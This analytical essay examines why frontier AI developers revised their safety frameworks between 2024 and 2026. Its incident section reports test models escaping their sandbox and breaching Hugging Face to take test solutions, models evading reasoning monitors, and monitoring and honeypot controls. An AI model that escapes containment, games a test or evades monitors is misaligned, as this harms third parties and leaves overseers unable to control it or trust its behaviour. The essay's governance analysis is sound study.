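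Still, v3.1 was more than a clarification. Anthropic said on its website that neither of its two updates significantly changed the substance of the policy, but in its change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the definition of this threshold. v3.1 replaced the v3.0 baseline, actual progress from 2018 to 2024, with the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe directly. The new definition also required that automated research plausibly be responsible for much of the acceleration.

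This condition mattered for Mythos. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model's scores, reports that growth on one index of AI capability jumps from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year if the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.6, a model released two months earlier. Two months is a short period for judging a trend, but on this measure the overall pace had more than doubled. Anthropic agreed that the gains were above its previous trend but attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. Its finding rested mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement that Mythos was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

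Anthropic changed the definition again in July, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The new definition also required progress to be twice as fast as the fastest extended pace Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Experience is a convincing explanation for these repeated rewrites, since Anthropic kept finding cases that the definition didn't settle when applying it to real models. A similar problem contributed to v3.0. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached an earlier version of the threshold without relying on subjective judgements. But experience doesn't explain why the changes in v3.1 and v3.4 both made the threshold harder to reach.

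### What OpenAI said it had learned

OpenAI gave experience as one of four reasons for its April 2025 revision, along with more capable models, more frequent releases and a growing number of rival developers. Some of the experience came from other companies. OpenAI said Meta's framework helped inform its five criteria for tracking a risk, and noted that its new reports resembled Anthropic's. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI didn't publish a list of its lapses, so outsiders have to infer most of the lessons from the changes to its framework.

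The clearest lesson was about how to test safeguards. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with the safeguards switched on, a method it has since called a "flawed approach". A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will score badly on a test made of dangerous questions, but the low score is little evidence of what a skilled attacker could get out of the model. The new framework instead requires staff to assess each safeguard separately in a Safeguards Report.

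This change addresses the problem and makes the rule stricter. OpenAI seems to have found the flaw mostly by planning for stronger models, rather than through experience. By its own account, even its most advanced models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks without any safeguards, so it had never had to rely on the old check to prevent a catastrophe.

OpenAI said it removed the low and medium risk levels because they had played no operational part in its work. In the original framework, as AGORA records it, OpenAI had expected graded levels to help it "get in front of escalating threats" and tailor its safeguards. If the lower levels had not done this, OpenAI could have attached duties to them instead of removing them. Removing them was simpler and probably changed little about which models it could release, since the main safeguards had always depended on the higher levels. But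 the public could no longer see a model rise from low to medium, which had been a sign that it was getting closer to High.

The five criteria gave OpenAI a consistent way to decide which risks to track. For instance, they helped OpenAI split up its old "model autonomy" category. It kept self-improvement as a tracked risk and moved autonomous replication to its research list because the threat models were not mature enough. This is a sensible way to sort risks, but a tracked risk must meet all five criteria, including that OpenAI can measure it. Even a serious danger can therefore lose its binding safeguards because nobody knows how to test for it.

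### The removal of persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, one of the four categories in its original framework. The category covered the danger that a model could be used to manipulate people on a large scale, for example with propaganda or to swing an election. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) said that the company would handle this risk through its rules on model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, as a result, OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before releasing them.

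OpenAI gave two reasons for no longer tracking persuasion under its framework. It said that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content, and that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It didn't explain what had changed in its reasoning since 2023, when it had considered persuasion serious enough to track alongside biological weapons.

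An AI safety researcher at another organisation, whom Goldman and Kahn did not name, defended OpenAI's decision. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer and more ambivalent risk than a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Anthropic had taken a similar view six months earlier. In a footnote to v2.0 of its framework, it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but left them out of its commitments because it thought they were not yet well enough understood. This makes OpenAI's decision look less unusual, though OpenAI was still giving up a test that Anthropic had never promised to run.

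Critics thought OpenAI was underestimating the danger of persuasion. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing. He thought the company was treating persuasion as an ordinary, reversible problem, and he doubted it would stay that way as models improved. The disagreement is largely about which models the rule was for. Propaganda like that of 2025 would rarely cause what OpenAI defines as severe harm, but a far more persuasive model might.

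Others suspected a commercial motive. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came close to posing them. OpenAI had already rated recent models, including o1 and GPT-4.5, at medium risk for persuasion. Under the old framework, it could not have released a model that still rated high, the next level up, with safeguards in place.

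However, the same two models had also reached medium risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI kept biological and chemical weapons as a tracked category, even though it expected its models to become capable of severe harm in that area soon. Keeping such a burdensome rule favours OpenAI's explanation that it was applying a general standard of severity, rather than dropping whichever rules were about to restrict it.

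That standard still doesn't fully explain the decision. In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research list because it couldn't fully study them. If the problem with persuasion was that it was hard to measure or poorly understood, it belonged on that list too, but OpenAI left it off. OpenAI also reported no failed test or new finding showing that the risk was smaller than it had believed in 2023. It said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are, but outsiders would no longer get a persuasion rating with each major release, which had been their easiest way to see whether the risk was growing.

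## When has new evidence of danger changed a framework?

Developers write safety frameworks so that they can respond to most new evidence of danger without changing the text. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer applies the safeguards the framework already requires. New evidence should lead to an amendment only if it exposes a danger the framework doesn't cover or shows that one of the framework's rules is wrong.

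For more than a year after April 2025, OpenAI could respond to worrying results without changing its framework, because it had already written the rules for models with High capability. In July 2025, it decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as having High biological and chemical capability. It activated the safeguards for that level, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. Its models then quickly got better at hacking. Their score on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a practice system, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. The company began planning as if each new model might reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity.

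### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company didn't know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the source.

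OpenAI (2026) reported that it had been testing how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and had left off the filters that protect its products. The models broke out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems, where they took solutions to the test. They also accessed a few accounts on other online services. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, and the company believes they were fixated on solving the test. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and asked Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to assess the models' behaviour.

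The incident showed that OpenAI's models could attack a real company and that OpenAI wasn't using its safeguards everywhere it needed them. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the breach. But the 2025 framework required full safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. The breach was therefore good evidence that the framework required too little protection during development.

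OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report revealed that in the weeks before the breach, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. The danger was therefore visible before the middle of July, but OpenAI did not change its practice until the models had broken into another company's systems.

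### Astra and the training pause

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

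Without waiting for a firm finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

On 18 August, OpenAI said that the breach and the Astra results had slowed it down. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other research jobs were waiting until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

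Before the breach, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as frontier training runs and internal use of its best models. Afterward, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If an alert suggests a serious security violation and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

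OpenAI estimated that this monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a substantial addition, though it applies only to the monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's computing.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. A day earlier, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) had covered a report that the company had disbanded the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI disputes that report.

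OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. Four days later, it designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, while using far less text. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and developed working attacks on both.

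### How much of the rewrite the evidence explains

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as its models improved, not simply a reaction to the breach. A company might well say this whether or not it was true, because it makes the company look better, so the order of events is more informative than the explanation.

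OpenAI's first restrictions came before the Astra finding. Immediately after the breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. By 21 July, it was accepting slower research in return for stricter controls. The breach is enough to explain these steps. But the 2025 framework already required safeguards during development for a Critical model, so OpenAI would probably have introduced something like the extra restrictions on Astra even without the Hugging Face breach.

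The new monitoring rule for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to explain without the breach, because the framework did not require the rule and it closes the gap that the breach exposed. OpenAI is right that the measures had more than one cause, but the breach seems to have prompted a large part of them.

OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and held back its largest training run while its rivals were free to continue, which suggests that it took the danger seriously. But it was also under unusual public pressure. By 10 August, members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). OpenAI might have accepted some of the same delays because it feared legislation and wanted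 to show that it could control its models. That fear is a less convincing explanation for the details, such as which research jobs had to move to new systems first.

The changes mostly concerned the risks that the new evidence revealed, as we would expect if the evidence caused them. OpenAI changed how it contains, monitors and trains models that might hack or act without permission. It also extended its alignment training, including training against deception and "reward hacking", to more of the training process. Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. The alignment training covers more than cybersecurity, but reward hacking was part of the problem because the models had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. OpenAI announced no change to its thresholds for biological weapons or AI self-improvement.

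The evidence also changed OpenAI's practice much faster than its policy. The company restricted its research within days of the breach and announced the rewrite about a month later. By 5 December, 109 days after that announcement, it had not published a new framework. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether the rewrite includes unrelated changes.

### Releasing Astra under the old framework

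In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra reached that level first. OpenAI then had to decide what safeguards a Critical model needed for release, with little guidance in the old framework beyond the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On 1 September, less than four weeks after it first could not rule out Critical capability, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards met this requirement.

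Part of OpenAI's case was that Astra resisted misuse better than earlier models. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had other protections for the requests that got through, including filters and limits on who could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

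OpenAI also had to show that Astra was unlikely to cause harm on its own, so it built a test based on the breach. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same hacking evaluation and set up "honeypots", tempting targets that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards on OpenAI's products, tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

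This large difference is what OpenAI would hope to see if its new alignment training had worked. Its size is slightly uncertain, because OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol on what appears to be the same test. A perfect score also doesn't rule out risk. For example, a model that makes no attempts in 100 tests could still have a true rate as high as about 3%.

A more serious problem is that a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz considered Astra highly aware of evaluations, and a honeypot modelled on a famous incident may be easy to recognise. OpenAI's monitoring for unauthorised actions relied partly on reading Astra's written reasoning, but the model's system card reported a substantial decline in how well this works, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*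 (2026).

OpenAI decided what the standard for a Critical model meant while deciding whether Astra, which was finished and awaiting release, met it. If the company had updated the framework first, as it had expected to, outsiders could have compared Astra with a standard written before anyone knew how Astra would score. None of this shows that OpenAI was wrong to release Astra.

OpenAI's later publications suggest what the new framework may require. In its September guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, OpenAI called for companies to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, it said it trains models in environments without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*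 (2026). OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

These are more specific than most of the 2025 text, and they cover the stage of development at which the breach happened. But OpenAI was still using the old thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the November system card for two newer models, both of which OpenAI rated as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, and it was the first model with that rating that the company had released to the public. In the same card, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests. This is new evidence against a safeguard that OpenAI's post-breach measures depend on, so the company now has more to address in the rewrite than it did in August.

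### Google DeepMind's 2025 revision

No comparable incident prompted Google DeepMind's September 2025 additions to its Frontier Safety Framework. The company added a risk category for harmful manipulation and expanded its approach to misaligned models that might "interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down their operations". Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment* quotes this wording from the announcement but mistakenly attributes the framework to OpenAI.

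DeepMind's decision to add manipulation to its framework is hard to explain by evidence alone. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework. Both companies could read the same published research on how AI systems influence people, and both had chatbots with very large numbers of users. If the evidence had been decisive, they should have made the same choice. They seem to have disagreed about whether manipulation could be severe enough, or measurable enough, to belong in a safety framework.

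The law is another possible explanation. In May 2026, OpenAI covered harmful manipulation and loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document on its legal obligations. This suggests that a developer may cover these subjects because regulators expect it to, even if it doesn't think they meet its own standard for severe harm.

About ten months before the Hugging Face breach, DeepMind expanded its approach to misaligned models that resist human control. That change looks more far-sighted after the breach, because OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to contain them, although they were trying to cheat on a test, not to prevent anyone from shutting them down. A developer can therefore improve its framework before it has strong evidence of a danger, but it has to rely more on its own judgement about which dangers are coming, and other developers may reasonably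 disagree.

### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's May 2026 revision of its RSP, v3.3, concerned a single danger. It changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, meaning weapons unlike those that already exist. Anthropic said the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". This reason concerns how to define the danger, and Anthropic did not mention any new finding about how dangerous its models were.

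The new threshold focuses on whether a model can substitute for the scarce human experts an attacker would need. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this narrower than the old version because it leaves out other ways a model might help. For example, if a weapons programme already has the right experts and a model makes them much faster, the danger grows. On Mowshowitz's reading, the model could still remain below the threshold because it hasn't replaced any of them.

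One possible defence of the change is that a lack of expertise is the main obstacle to making a novel weapon, so a threshold based on expertise would raise fewer false alarms and still catch the models that matter most. To support this, Anthropic would need evidence that attackers with enough experts don't face other serious obstacles that a model could remove.

Anthropic published its Risk Report on 14 August, eleven weeks after v3.3 took effect, so the report can't have prompted the change. But it shows how Anthropic applied the new threshold. According to a summary on Webull, a share-trading platform, the company stopped short of saying that its models could replace the scarce experts. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low but stressed that this was very uncertain. With so much uncertainty, the exact definition matters, because a model clearly below one version of a threshold may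 be close to another.

Experience explains v3.3 better than new evidence of danger does. Anthropic had devoted a chapter of an earlier Risk Report to novel weapons, so it had practice assessing its models for this threat. It may have found that the old threshold did not describe the danger well. New evidence of danger would more likely have led it to widen the threshold or strengthen the safeguards.

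### Evidence that led to no amendment at Anthropic

Anthropic also received bad news in 2026 that doesn't appear to have led to a new version of its RSP. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the company had left its bioweapon filters off for contractor chats for eleven months. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there might be similar gaps elsewhere. It also raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings, from very low to low.

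In the case of the filters, this is partly reasonable. Anthropic's policy was to use them, but it hadn't done so, and rewriting a rule doesn't help if staff aren't following it. However, the gap lasted eleven months, which suggests that the company wasn't checking its safeguards often enough. Its policy could have required regular checks.

Hacking offers a closer comparison with OpenAI. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, as Axios reports. OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework, but Anthropic made no such announcement about the RSP. One difference is that OpenAI also had a model that might be Critical. The companies' frameworks also treat hacking differently. Cyberattacks are one of OpenAI's three tracked risks, whereas Anthropic leaves them out of its main threat models because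 it considers them not catastrophic enough on their own. Mowshowitz understands that argument but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with the risk anyway.

OpenAI had to assess whether Astra had crossed a threshold in its framework, and what the framework required if it had. Anthropic's models could become much better at hacking without crossing a comparable threshold in the RSP, so the company could more easily treat its incidents as a problem for its security staff. But when evidence of a risk appears, a framework that leaves out that risk needs amending more than one that already covers it.

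## Which new ways of using models forced changes?

Developers may also need to amend a framework when they start using models in ways its rules didn't anticipate, even if nobody has found a new danger. The first frameworks suited companies that trained a large model, tested it and released it to the public as a chatbot. Companies have since improved models without large new training runs, used them internally for weeks before release, and let them work for hours with tools. They can also publish a model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, or offer the model only to vetted customers.

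A company may amend its framework after such a shift because the old rule didn't make sense for the new use, or because the rule would have blocked a product the company wanted to launch. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations, because a company that was already selling a product didn't need an amendment to permit it, unless it had been breaking its own rule.

### Models that improve without a large training run

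OpenAI moved to automated tests in 2025 partly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models "more frequently and sometimes without major new training runs". A developer that tests only when it trains a bigger model would miss these gains. A developer that updates its models often also can't easily run a laboratory study for each update.

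In an example in its 2025 framework, OpenAI treats the step from its o1 model to o3 as one generation and says an equivalent step at five times the speed would take about four weeks. This implies that the original step took about 20 weeks, while OpenAI committed only to reviewing the framework at least once a year.

OpenAI also applies the framework to incremental updates and distilled models, as well as new frontier models, if the updated or distilled models' abilities increase unexpectedly and significantly. But it needs some kind of test to notice such an increase. When OpenAI fine-tunes or distils a model from one it has already judged to be below High, it ordinarily requires no extra safety measures unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain.

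OpenAI had already released o1 and o3-mini before this amendment, so it didn't need new rules to launch reasoning models. It may have needed them to keep releasing models so often, but that pace was partly its own choice. Better reasoning made frequent releases possible, but OpenAI could have released fewer models and kept expert-led testing for each one.

Six months earlier, Anthropic had responded to the same problem in almost the opposite way, by choosing to run full assessments less often. Frequent improvements gave both companies a reason to revisit their testing schedules but didn't determine which schedule they adopted.

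### Models that only the company uses

A model can do damage before its release if staff give it access to the company's systems. In its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers the risk that a model could use such access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

Anthropic had earlier treated internal use as a reason for lighter safeguards. In v2.0 of its RSP, it required intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, for ASL-3 models with general access. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, it instead required access controls and monitoring. Lighter safeguards for internal use make sense if the danger is a malicious user, because a company can vet its staff, but vetting doesn't prevent a model from misbehaving on its own.

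OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment once a model reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about ten months after introducing the rule.

However, OpenAI's table of thresholds lists only security controls for models that reach High in AI self-improvement. This gap is odd, because a model that speeds up OpenAI's research would do much of that work inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new attention to misalignment during internal deployment as much better than the original framework's single sentence on alignment, but found the proposed safeguards inadequate.

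Anthropic made a broader change in v3.0, in February 2026. It promised that its Risk Reports would cover internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. At a minimum, these include any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Anthropic also defined one of its thresholds partly by how people use a model. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. In the Mythos system card, Anthropic said it believed that several past models would have met this definition, so it was already using such models before the rule existed. It is therefore hard to argue that Anthropic added the reporting duty to permit a product, since the new rule only gave it more to disclose.

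### Mythos and the rules on unreleased models

A difficult case for the new reporting rule soon arose. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company was worried enough about the model's abilities that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use. The current RSP still doesn't require such a review.

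Under v3.0, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model posed significant extra risk. It published one for Mythos on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began on 24 February. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a critical post, concludes that it is unclear whether this was late. The policy set no deadline for making the determination, so the 30 days might have started well after 24 February, or not at all. Anthropic judged that the risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers could disagree about whether that increase was significant.

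The post's argument about Anthropic's partners is stronger. The company also had to publish a discussion when it "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model, and some partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before 7 April. One reader replied that a public deployment naturally means one the general public can use, which Mythos wasn't. Others pointed out that Anthropic had cited this clause in the system card as though it applied. If the first reader is right, Anthropic broke no rule, but its policy did not specifically cover a model that outside companies were using and the public could not.

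Seven weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released v3.3, which it said "refines our approach to off-cycle updates". Off-cycle updates are analyses of individual models that Anthropic publishes separately from its regular Risk Reports. The table shows when it must publish one for an internal model.

| Version | The model's risks must significantly exceed those of | Risks that count |
|---|---|---|
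| v3.0 | Anthropic's public models | Those linked to any of the policy's four capability thresholds |
| v3.1 | Models covered by an earlier Risk Report | The same |
| v3.3 onward | All models for which Anthropic has publicly analysed such risks | Misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research |

The new comparison saves Anthropic some repetition. Under v3.1, it had to compare each newly released model with those in its latest Risk Report. The most capable model in the February report was Claude Opus 4.6, so any release well above that level would have needed a new discussion, even if it was weaker than Mythos Preview. The comparison now also includes models analyzed in system cards. The drawback is that even a brief analysis in a system card can raise the capability level above which the next model needs a new discussion.

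Anthropic also stopped counting biological and chemical weapons among the risks that can trigger an update on an internal model. Misuse is less likely when only staff can use a model, but someone could still steal it. The missing filters on Anthropic's contractor chats suggest that the company doesn't always control non-public access as well as it intends.

These changes fixed one fault the post had identified. The old policy used a confusing footnote to explain which risks counted, and the new one names them in the main text. But Anthropic still didn't define public deployment or set a deadline for deciding whether an internal model needs an update. If it had mainly wanted to prevent another dispute like the one over Mythos, it would probably have fixed those gaps first. It seems more likely that Anthropic wanted to avoid repetitive reports, though it didn't explain its reasons.

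Outsiders have since learned about at least one model that Anthropic doesn't plan to sell, Model 2, which appears in the company's August Risk Report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains but doesn't intend to release. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

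That report covered Anthropic's models only up to 15 July, 30 days before publication, the longest gap v3.4 allows. Since Anthropic can also wait six months between reports, a model that its staff started using on 16 July might not appear in one until February 2027. Until then, outsiders would depend on the off-cycle rule, which applies only once Anthropic decides that the model is risky enough.

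### Agents that work for hours

OpenAI released agents before it had written detailed rules for them. By April 2025, it had launched Operator, which uses a web browser for its user, and deep research, which searches the web and writes reports. The early frameworks considered autonomy, but Anthropic, for instance, was mainly worried about a model that could copy itself and survive on its own, which is a different problem from supervising an agent during a long job for a customer.

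In the 2025 revision, OpenAI added "Long-range Autonomy" to its research list. This is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction. If a model is also High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI lists requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment as its response. As examples of safeguards, it suggests a second AI that monitors the agent's actions, human approval for some actions, and a log that nobody can edit. OpenAI put off deciding how the category should affect deployment.

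By September 2026, OpenAI had gone well beyond these suggestions without amending the text. It prepared to release Astra with a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops work that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users may be able to review the action and continue. If another company runs Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task simply stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agents.

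These interruptions make the product worse for customers, which suggests that OpenAI thought the monitor was necessary. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to build it, since it needed adequate safeguards to release Astra. It released Astra and the monitor together. The rule OpenAI wrote for agents in 2025 was too vague to determine what the safeguard should be.

### Weights that anyone can download

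Once a model's weights are published, most of the developer's usual safeguards stop working. The developer can't monitor the model on someone else's computer, ban the user or fix a jailbreak, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model or its training data is the most likely to keep working of the safeguards against misuse that OpenAI lists, but an attacker might still put the knowledge back.

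Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, releasing the weights of an existing model can require a new assessment, even if OpenAI has already approved the model for use on its own servers. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, its testers should also try fine-tuning the model, because an attacker could do the same.

These rules applied to any weights that OpenAI released after April 2025. They also fit the technical explanation well, since testing a model behind a company's filters gives only weak evidence about the same model without them. By naming weight release as a possible change, OpenAI confirmed that its framework allowed such releases, but it also made the testing harder.

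The rules may still be too weak, because people keep finding ways to get more out of models after release. OpenAI can respond by adding safeguards to a model it hosts or withdrawing access to it, but it can't recall published weights. OpenAI set no wider margin below the High capability threshold for publishing weights, though it would make sense to require one.

### Release to selected users

Anthropic was preparing for restricted access long before it released Mythos. When it published v2.0 in October 2024, it said it was developing a system to adjust safeguards for partners after vetting their trustworthiness and the benefits of their planned uses. About a year and a half later, it gave partners access to Mythos Preview under terms that limited their use of the model to cybersecurity.

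But Anthropic said in the system card that its decision to keep Mythos from the public didn't come from the RSP. The decision was largely a response to the model's hacking ability, which the policy doesn't treat as one of its main threats. Anthropic then made restricted release a regular practice. It offered its next model in two forms: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with some biology and cybersecurity safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. It did the same with version 5.1, limiting direct access to Mythos to vetted people and organisations.

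Anthropic didn't need to amend its policy for any of this. The paired releases avoid the dispute over what counts as a public deployment, because the public can use one version of the model. A future model that only partners can use would raise the question again.

The case that an amendment allowed a later product is much stronger for OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that before the April 2025 revision, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a medium risk. A version for professional defenders has to keep much of its hacking ability even with safeguards on, so a very capable one could have exceeded that limit no matter how carefully OpenAI chose the users.

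The 2025 framework instead lets OpenAI count "trust-based access" as a safeguard. The company can argue that a release is safe enough because the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. It can support this argument by checking identities or expanding access gradually. It relied on this approach for Astra, planning to offer the most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

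It is unclear whether OpenAI had such a product in mind in April 2025. The company expected its models to become dangerous soon, but it didn't treat one as High in cybersecurity for another ten months. The amendment also made technical sense, because a model's risk depends partly on who can use it, which the old test ignored.

The framework is weaker on how OpenAI should check that its trust is justified. For testing whether a model resists misuse, it suggests expert attacks on the safeguards, public rewards for finding jailbreaks, and benchmarks. For trust-based access, it suggests only widening access gradually and watching for abuse. OpenAI might therefore discover that it trusted the wrong person only after that person has started misusing the model.

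## Do changes cluster around model launches and threshold crossings?

OpenAI published its April 2025 framework one day before it released o3, a more capable reasoning model. A month later, Anthropic narrowed a security rule eight days before it released the first model that had to meet it. Either company may have changed its rules so that it could launch on time. But some revisions will come just before a launch by chance, so the dates are weak evidence of this until we know how often to expect such coincidences.

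### How close the revisions came to launches

The table covers revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from October 2024 to early April 2026. Each launch is dated to the day the company announced the model. The last column assumes that each company's major launches come at random, once every 60 days on average. The chance that the next launch follows within d days is then 1 − exp(−d/60).

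| Revision | Date | Next major launch | Gap in days | Chance of a gap this short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP v2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 7 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind, second version | 4 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental), 5 February 2025 | 1 | 1.7% |
| Anthropic, RSP v2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 | 58% |
| OpenAI, second version | 15 April 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 1 | 1.7% |
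| Anthropic, RSP v2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Google DeepMind, third version | 22 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 57 | 61% |
| Anthropic, RSP v3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 42 | 50% |
| Anthropic, RSP v3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 5 | 8% |

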